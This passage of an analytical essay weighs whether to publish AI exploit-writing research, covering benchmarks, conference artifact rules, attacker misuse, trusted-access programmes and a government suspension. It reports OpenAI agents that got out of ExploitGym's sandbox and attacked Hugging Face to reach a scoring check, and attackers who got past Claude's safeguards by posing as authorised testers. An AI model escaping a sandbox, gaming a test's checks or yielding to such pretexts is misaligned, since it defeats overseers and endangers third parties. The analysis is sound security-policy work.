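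Rohlf therefore showed that GPT-4's 87 per cent success rate may not be the rate at which it wrote exploits itself, but he didn't show that it copied them. In the first paper, Fang and colleagues say that many vulnerability disclosures lack step-by-step instructions, so an attacker has to work out the steps. That may be true in general, but if Rohlf's count is right, it describes the vulnerabilities they tested poorly. In a follow-up study, they and several others reported that teams of agents could exploit flaws without being given any description of them. Withholding the description removes the easiest way to look up an exploit, but the follow-up results can't show what the agent did in the first study.

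Later benchmarks provide much better evidence that agents can write exploits. In ExploitGym, Wang and colleagues blocked general web access and rejected copies of known exploits, and many tasks had no widely available exploit to copy.

The paper also describes one attack in detail. GPT-5.4 received a five-line input that crashed only a debugging version of Chrome's JavaScript engine. The flaw was first reported after the model's training data ended. The agent found a way to trigger it in the ordinary version and, in eight steps, turned it into an exploit that ran its own code. The exploit stopped working when the researchers turned the usual defences back on, but the agent had still done far more than find an existing exploit and run it. Anthropic's test with Firefox patches also suggests that models can build exploits themselves.

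Current agents can write exploits for at least some real flaws. It remains unclear how many exploits GPT-4 wrote in 2024. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents reached the internet during ExploitGym runs that were supposed to keep them off it, so outsiders still need logs to check newer results.

### When a conference wants both ethics and openness

USENIX, an association that runs one of the leading academic security conferences, has tried to turn these choices into rules. For the 2026 conference, it required each final paper to include an appendix on ethics and another on open science. In the ethics appendix, authors had to analyse how the research affected different groups of people or justify another approach. The open science appendix covered the paper's artifacts, meaning the code, data and other materials behind the results. Under its *Ethics and open science policy*, USENIX could reject a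 paper whose authors didn't share these artifacts publicly, even if reviewers had already accepted it.

For research on exploits, the two requirements can conflict, because the artifact a reviewer most needs to see may be a working attack. USENIX allowed exceptions, giving zero-day exploits as an example of material that might be too sensitive to publish. Authors had to convince the reviewers that an exception was justified, and if they failed, they had to share the material or have the paper rejected. They also had to publish everything that wasn't sensitive.

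In its preliminary call for papers for the 2027 conference, USENIX still requires an open-science appendix and accepts "adversarial risk" as a reason to keep an artifact private. It strongly encourages an ethics appendix but no longer requires one, although reviewers will still assess the ethics of each paper and may reject it on those grounds.

These rules require a team to explain in writing why it withheld an exploit, but not why it published one, unless the reviewers ask. Not having to justify publication saves needless paperwork for most research. For exploits, however, publication is the decision that should require an explanation, because a team can release a withheld exploit later but can't take back a published one.

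Reviewers can check sensitive artifacts privately. In 2026, at least two committee members examined each submitted artifact, and they had to keep it confidential and delete it afterwards. USENIX allowed authors to submit exploits that were still under embargo. A paper could earn a badge for reproduced results even if some of its files stayed private, so readers would still know that people outside the team had repeated the work.

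However, reviewers may be unable to repeat an AI agent's runs. OpenAI's default filters blocked GPT-5.5's attempts on ExploitGym, so a reviewer with an ordinary account would probably have failed to reproduce the model's score. Companies also change their hosted models. A saved exploit is easier to check because a reviewer can replay it in the test environment without the model.

Delaying publication is simpler, and peer review already takes a long time. A paper submitted by the first 2027 deadline, 25 August 2026, can be published no earlier than 14 January 2027, 142 days later. If the authors reported a flaw on deadline day, a 90-day disclosure period would end on 23 November, before they learned whether the paper was accepted. They can also ask USENIX to hold an accepted paper until the conference opens in August. But the rules let authors post a preprint during the review, and a preprint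 that includes details of the flaw removes the benefit of the delay.

A delay in release also needs an end date. CyberGym and ExploitGym limit the delay to 90 days, whereas Zhang and colleagues plan to release their remaining builds as fixes come out. If a maintainer never fixes a flaw, other researchers may never get the build. Withholding it protects the app's users, but how much of the study others can check then depends on a maintainer who had no part in it.

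Fang et al. and Heldt et al. offered access on request. This works only if the researchers keep answering requests and are willing to help people who doubt their results. Neither group explained in detail who would qualify. USENIX recommends that authors put sensitive files in a permanent repository with restricted access and everything else in a public one. The authors still decide who gets access, but the files don't disappear when a student graduates or a company closes a project. If authors restrict files that aren't sensitive, USENIX withdraws its acceptance of the paper.

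### Protecting the answers to a benchmark

Publishing answers can ruin a test even if they pose little danger to users. Heldt and colleagues describe this as a dilemma because publishing tasks and solutions lets others reproduce the study, but may also let later models learn the solutions in training or look them up during the test.

Every CyberGym task comes with a patch and an input that triggers the flaw. According to Wang and colleagues, the developers of Claude, Kimi and GLM have all used the benchmark to evaluate new models, so memorised answers could inflate several companies' scores.

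Even a description of the scoring can affect a test. In July 2026, many of OpenAI's agents kept attacking Hugging Face because they knew about ExploitGym's second check. Readers of the paper need to know about that check to interpret the scores, but an agent with web access can read the paper too.

The place where researchers store private answers becomes a target, as Hugging Face did. When the flaws are old, stealing the answers mainly damages the benchmark. But criminals would also want the exploits that Heldt and colleagues collected for unpatched flaws.

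The safest approach is to have fewer answers that can leak. ExploitGym's secrets are random, so nobody can take them from a file in advance, and Wang and colleagues have no complete exploit for many of the tasks. The drawback is that they don't know which of those tasks are possible.

The Android benchmark avoids the need for a list of answers in another way, by checking for broken rules instead of known flaws. This let Zhang and colleagues publish all 495 checks without revealing how to break any of the rules. They hid the checks from the agents they tested, but a future model that has read them will know which changes count as a success. The team can write new checks and run its saved exploits against them, which is a good reason to keep those exploits even while they remain private.

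Answers that a team has to keep are safest on machines that the agents under test can't reach, and away from the platform that hosts the public part of the benchmark. The team can publish a hash of each answer, as Anthropic does for unreported flaws, so that readers can later confirm that the answer hasn't changed. Once new tasks have replaced the old ones and users have had time to patch, the team can publish the old answers too.

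## Whether publishing results helps attackers or defenders more

Research on AI exploitation is dual-use, which means that the same knowledge can help some people attack systems and help others protect them. The case for withholding a result rests on four premises:

1. The result teaches attackers something new.
2. They can use it before defenders respond.
3. Withholding it would delay them.
4. The delay prevents more harm than defenders suffer from not having the result.

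If all four are true, researchers should withhold the result, at least for a while. The case for publishing it runs as follows:

1. Attackers will learn the result anyway.
2. Defenders and lawmakers act only on public evidence.
3. Well-connected organisations hear about secret results, while everyone else goes without.
4. Secrecy therefore costs defenders more than it costs attackers.

These arguments conflict less than they seem to. Attackers may well learn a result anyway, but withholding it can still help if they learn it later. Someone who favours publication can accept that secrecy delays attackers and still think that defenders would have gained more from having the result during that time. The two sides disagree about how many attackers secrecy delays, for how long, and what defenders would do with the result in the meantime. They also tend to have different material in mind. The claim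 that attackers learn something new is most plausible for a working exploit or attack tool, while the claim that lawmakers need public evidence is most plausible for a success rate.

### Attacks after disclosure

Most of the evidence on how attackers respond to publication comes from ordinary software flaws. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) summarises a study by Bilge and Dumitras, in which they searched records from 11 million computers and identified 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before anyone disclosed them. These attacks had lasted 312 days on average. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by up to 100,000 times. A few attackers had learned about the flaws without any publication, but disclosure brought in many more. Even if attackers would eventually learn about a flaw without publication, the best-informed can therefore do so long before the rest.

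Disclosure often comes with a patch, and the patch may attract attackers more than the announcement does. Arora and colleagues (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, found that patched flaws attracted more attacks on average than either secret flaws or published flaws with no patch. Attackers may have been targeting systems that had not yet installed the patch, but vendors may also patch flaws in popular software first, and attackers would prefer those flaws anyway.

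*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) describes public exploit code and real attacks as "only loosely linked", although people worry most about working exploits. Many flaws with public exploit code are never exploited, and many attacks use unpublished code. Public exploit code is also uncommon. A study by Householder and colleagues, summarised in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, found it for 3,164 of 75,807 CVE entries, or about 4 per cent. When it did appear, it did so after a median of two days.

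Researchers tend to write exploits for important flaws, which attackers also prefer, so comparing flaws with and without public exploit code can't reveal what publication caused. A loose link between public code and attacks therefore doesn't show that the code is harmless. Ransbotham and Mitra (2016), in *Should people who discover a software vulnerability make the information public?*, come closer to measuring the effect of publication by comparing methods of disclosure. They conclude that full disclosure leads to attacks but that the attacks end sooner. Both attackers and defenders evidently respond to publication, and the total harm depends on whether a short burst of attacks does more damage than a longer campaign that fewer people notice.

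Defenders can also learn from exploit code. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (2026) describes a way to turn a public proof of concept into a rule that detects the same attack in a system's logs. Of the 45 flaws in the paper's evaluation, 37 had a published detection rule. For 33 of those 37, a Python proof of concept had been public for a median of 22 days before the first rule. Attackers could read the code during that time, but defenders could have used it to write the rule sooner.

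AI has made public exploit code less reliable. After the PHP patches of 21 October 2026, hundreds of broken AI-written proofs of concept appeared online, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). Defenders had to check each one. The broken exploits presumably wasted some attackers' time too, but an attacker needs only one that works.

### What attackers have done with AI

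In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic believed the group was working for the Chinese state. It estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people made the main decisions. The group got past Claude's safeguards by pretending to do authorised security testing, and it relied mostly on ordinary open-source hacking tools. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the group needed unpublished research.

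Anthropic later reviewed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, 560 of them had used AI to write malware, and the share of actors that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33 to 56 per cent over the year. These figures cover only the people Anthropic caught, so better detection could explain part of the rise.

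Google's reports show how quickly attackers' methods are developing. *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* (May 2026) described the first zero-day exploit that Google believed an attacker had developed with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, but Google thinks its discovery of the exploit may have prevented that. In September, Google said it had "not yet observed" attackers using fully autonomous pipelines against real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026).

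By November it had found a framework called exploit_agent on a server that its operator had left exposed. Without human intervention, the framework compares the code of popular web applications before and after a patch, looks for the flaw the patch fixed, writes an exploit and runs it. It was connected to several AI models, some running locally, and was labeled a pilot in a comment in one of its files. The server also held data stolen from victims, but that doesn't prove the automated exploits had obtained it.

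Google also cited an attack on the print-management software PaperCut in August 2026. Mynavi News' *Google、AIが人の手を借りずにサイバー攻撃を実行する事例を初確認* (2026) reports that, four days after the flaws became public, attackers were using language models to develop and test exploits and to choose targets for a large-scale attack.

Google sells AI products for defence, and its chief analyst, John Hultquist, used the November report to argue that defenders should adopt AI agents. But according to Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*, he also said that attackers mostly "are still going after known, unfixed issues", only faster and on a larger scale. This supports the premise that attackers can act before defenders respond. It is weaker support for withholding research, because exploit_agent starts from patches, which maintainers have to release.

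### Why a capability has no patch

The norms of coordinated disclosure assume that a published flaw will usually get fixed. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warned AI researchers against borrowing those norms without checking that assumption. OpenAI had by then delayed the release of its text generator GPT-2 and called its policy "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Critics who wanted immediate release had also used arguments from computer security.

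Shevlane and Dafoe gave several reasons why disclosing a software flaw often helps defenders. A maintainer can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and users can easily get it through an update. Attackers are also fairly likely to find the flaw on their own. Misuse of AI is often harder to correct because it exploits ordinary social habits. For example, criminals have used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive by telephone, and no update can stop people from recognising one another by voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do security more harm than good in a significant fraction of cases.

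Findings about AI exploitation fall between these types. The flaws in a benchmark all have, or could have, patches, but nobody can issue a patch for the capability that lets a model exploit a third of them. Defenders can still update faster or add layers of protection, and AI companies can restrict the model.

Even for individual flaws, incomplete patches and slow updates weaken the case for disclosure, while more frequent rediscovery would strengthen it.

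Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication makes the greatest difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone" of ability, who can use a finding but could not have discovered it themselves. Beginners can't apply a research paper, and the best attackers may not need it. Working exploit code extends the zone to people with very little skill. Judging the effects of publication only by what the most capable state hackers already know is therefore a mistake.

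They also reject a common argument for publishing, that another research group will soon publish the same result. If every group reasons this way, all of them publish and none takes responsibility. Researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This objection does not apply to the argument that attackers will discover the result themselves, because no agreement among researchers would prevent that.

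### Comparing attack and repair

An agent that can exploit a flaw may also be able to repair it. If it repairs flaws more reliably than it exploits them, publishing its abilities would seem less dangerous. When Heldt and colleagues tested both tasks, agents scored higher on repair in two of the five nonpublic environments and higher on attack in the other three. They averaged 0.33 on attack and 0.50 on repair in one environment, but 0.60 on attack and 0.08 on repair in another.

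On 209 publicly disclosed flaws, GPT-5.5 completed 201 attacks and 178 repairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 167 attacks and 120 repairs. GPT-5.3-Codex completed more repairs (175) than attacks (161), but that difference could be due to chance. The attack and repair scores also measure different things. In the nonpublic environments, for example, a repair had to keep the program working as well as stop the attack. These results therefore don't show whether AI helps attackers or defenders more in general.

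In 92 of the 524 periods in which a defender's work had stopped the original exploit, at least one other exploit still succeeded, though in some of these periods the defender was still working on the repair. In another experiment, the attacking agent could read each patch before responding, and it won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender had changed the code. That result overstates the attacker's strength, because a patch that broke the program also counted as a win for the attacker. All of these attacks took place in tests, so they don't show what happens after real-world disclosure.

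The study provides a little evidence about the effect of disclosing details. When agents received a hint about the flaw's location in the source code, average repair scores rose by 0.11 to 0.19 in three environments and did not change in the other two. A smaller experiment with GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model, included seven comparisons of attacks with and without the hint. One attack score improved, two fell and four stayed the same. Knowing a flaw's location may therefore help with repair more than with attack, but seven comparisons are too few to establish this, and a location gives an attacker much less information than an exploit does.

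### Scores, methods, tools and models

Publishing a model's success rate is very different from publishing instructions, a finished tool or the model itself. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that a scientific insight is most useful to skilled people who could almost have found it themselves, while code helps people with less skill, and a trained model helps people who couldn't afford to train one.

Companies already announce success rates when they launch a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra's ExploitGym score. A university that withheld its own score for the same model would hide almost nothing from attackers, but would leave everyone else without a check on the company's claim.

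It is less clear that lawmakers need that public check, because governments can act on private evidence. *Policy Pulse* reports, for example, that the US government has been building a classified benchmark for advanced models under an executive order. A more convincing argument for publishing is that outsiders cannot tell whether a government's decision was justified if the evidence is secret.

Detailed methods are more useful to attackers, especially when a model needs a lot of guidance. This advantage probably shrinks as models get better at working out the steps without a carefully written prompt.

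The best recent evidence on finished tools comes from ARTEX, an open-source framework that uses AI agents for penetration testing (authorised attacks on a system to find its weaknesses). A developer using the name Autumn-27 released it in July 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*, the FBI says attackers have used it since at least August, sometimes gaining privileged access in under three hours. Attackers used it against South Korean financial institutions and stole the personal data of about 67,000 people.

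The developer withdrew ARTEX on 8 October and said it was meant only for authorised testing. NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* reports that modified copies, archived versions and a paid edition remained available. According to Shivam's *ARTEX explained*, in November the security company Check Point identified 2,557 systems that had hosted ARTEX control panels, of which 1,608 were publicly accessible. Some of these systems may belong to legitimate testers.

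The argument for restraint applies better to ARTEX than to a benchmark score. According to the FBI, ARTEX allows people with minimal expertise to carry out sophisticated attacks, which puts them in Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone. However, attackers were also using the similar frameworks CAIRN, CyberStrikeAI, PentAGI and HexStrike AI. Some attackers who used ARTEX would probably have used one of these if it had not been released, so the number of attacks involving ARTEX does not show how many its release caused.

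ARTEX also has no AI model of its own, so its users have to connect one. The FBI found that they mostly chose DeepSeek's Flash models, which were cheap, fairly capable and had no observable safeguards against requests presented as penetration testing. ARTEX can also use Claude and GPT models, whose developers can ban accounts. Developers can't cut off people who run a model on their own machines.

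There is little reason to withhold a score but much more reason to withhold a ready-to-run tool, because the tool may keep spreading after researchers withdraw it. Researchers can usually publish the score at once and describe the method in general terms. Before releasing a tool, they should ask who could attack systems only with its help.

### Giving defenders a head start

Trusted access is meant as a compromise between secrecy and general release. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, studied the idea with a game in which an AI laboratory moves first. The laboratory can release a new model to everyone, withhold it from everyone, or give it to defenders for a set period before releasing it. An attacker and a defender then race to find the same flaws. Two of the paper's four authors also worked on Heldt and colleagues' study, so the two papers aren't fully independent.

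The attacker needs to find the flaw and write an exploit. The defender has to find it, write a patch, test the patch and release it. Time passes in weekly rounds, and a better model raises the chance of completing each stage in a given week. If that chance is κ, the stage takes 1/κ weeks on average, so the whole task takes:

T = 1/κ₁ + 1/κ₂ + … + 1/κₙ

For example, the paper's estimates for Claude Mythos Preview are 0.31 per week for finding a flaw and 0.26 per week for writing an exploit. An attacker using it would need about 7.1 weeks (1/0.31 + 1/0.26) to do both. The table applies the same formula to the other cases. The formula covers a single flaw and leaves out the attacker's option of working backwards from a patch.

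| Who has which model | Attacker has an exploit | Defender releases a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Both have Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Only the defender has Mythos Preview | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Giving both sides the better model speeds up both, but more than doubles the attacker's lead, from about 1.5 weeks to 3.1. Giving it only to the defender puts the defender ahead, but users are still exposed for some time afterwards because, under the game's assumptions, a patch takes nine weeks to reach everyone.

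In the full game with two flaws, the laboratory did best by giving defenders Mythos Preview 24 weeks before anyone else. There were 0.27 attacks per round, compared with 0.34 when it was released to everyone at once. With one flaw, the best head start was 12 weeks. The best length also depends on how much the laboratory loses by delaying, which the authors had to assume. The finding that some head start is best is more reliable than the exact number of weeks. It held in 80 to 95 per cent of the simulations in which the authors varied the models' abilities within their estimated range.

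Those abilities are doubtful because nobody measured them. The authors had GPT-5.1 take on five expert roles, such as malware analyst and compliance officer, and estimate the weekly chances from benchmark results. The authors also say that improving the model equally for both sides can leave defenders worse off. In their main comparison, from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attacks became more frequent but defenders ended up slightly better off overall, so "little benefit" would be a fairer summary of that comparison.

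The game is about releasing a model, so it doesn't show that researchers should withhold their papers. It also treats all defenders as one person with immediate access, but a laboratory has to choose which defenders to give access to.

### Project Glasswing and Daybreak

Anthropic faced that choice in April 2026, when it launched Project Glasswing to give selected organisations access to Mythos Preview before any public release. Its partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan. Landolt and colleagues report that Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox, compared with 22 from its earlier work with Opus 4.6. According to *Policy Pulse*, by June Anthropic had expanded the programme from roughly 50 organisations to about 150 in more than 15 countries, and the initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity.

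Project Glasswing partners at first had to keep their findings within the programme. Anthropic later allowed them to tell other companies' security teams, regulators, open-source maintainers, the press and the public, provided they followed responsible disclosure norms. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that regulators had privately argued against keeping findings inside a group that excluded most financial supervisors. The change made it easier to warn people outside the programme who run the same vulnerable software, but it did not let those people use Mythos to examine their own software.

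Heldt and colleagues ran GPT-6 Sol on their nonpublic environments through Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for vetted security users. Across 15 matched pairs of tasks, the model averaged 0.20 on repair and 0.13 on attack, but leaving out one environment put attack ahead. This is too little evidence to tell whether Daybreak favours defenders. The study also didn't compare the same model with and without trusted access.

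### The defenders left outside

Critics of Glasswing object that a few dozen large organisations got to use Mythos before everyone else. The organisations left out often have smaller security teams and may need the help more. ARTEX's record supports this concern. The FBI says ARTEX is particularly effective against systems that get little attention, such as supplier portals and old services, and that attackers can use a weakly defended supplier to reach a larger company.

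Ordinary access to a restricted model doesn't fully solve this, because its filters may block legitimate defensive work, as they did when Hugging Face investigated the July intrusion. Heldt and colleagues' results also suggest that defenders need to attack their own patches, since stopping one exploit often left another that worked. A model that refuses to write exploits is of limited use for testing patches this way.

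Supporters of restricted access can reply that a partner's work protects people outside the programme. Everyone who updates Firefox benefits from Mozilla's 271 fixes. If Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone at once, attackers could have searched for the same flaws while Mozilla was still repairing them.

This is a good reply for widely used software whose maker is in the programme. It doesn't help a hospital that wrote its own booking system or a small supplier with a neglected customer portal, because no partner will examine their code. A wider programme could admit such organisations, perhaps through security firms that serve many of them, but each new user adds an account that an attacker could steal or obtain by deception. Vetting matters because attackers can claim to be doing authorised testing, as GTG-1002 did.

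The value of a head start also depends on how far attackers' models lag behind. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to 12 months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards. In Heldt and colleagues' nonpublic environments, GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, averaged 0.59 on attack, and Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.60. That comparison did not include Mythos, which had a very large lead over an earlier GLM model on ExploitGym. But once attackers can get a similar model elsewhere, restricting access mainly hinders people who follow the rules.

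Even vetted defenders can suddenly lose access to AI models. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It also released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, to Glasswing's authorised defenders that day. Three days later, the US government used its export-control powers to order that all access to both models be suspended. *Policy Pulse* reports that Anthropic disabled them for every customer worldwide.

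The stated reason was a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, that involved asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic said competing models could routinely do the same and that such a narrow problem did not justify recalling the product. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

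The government may have had good reasons that it couldn't make public, but it published no technical threshold for the decision. Other laboratories therefore could not tell what would trigger another recall, and researchers could not test whether the jailbreak gave attackers anything new. The suspension was evidently temporary, since the UK AI Security Institute reported on tests of Mythos 5 in August. While it lasted, it kept Glasswing's defenders from using either model but did not affect attackers who ran models on their own machines.
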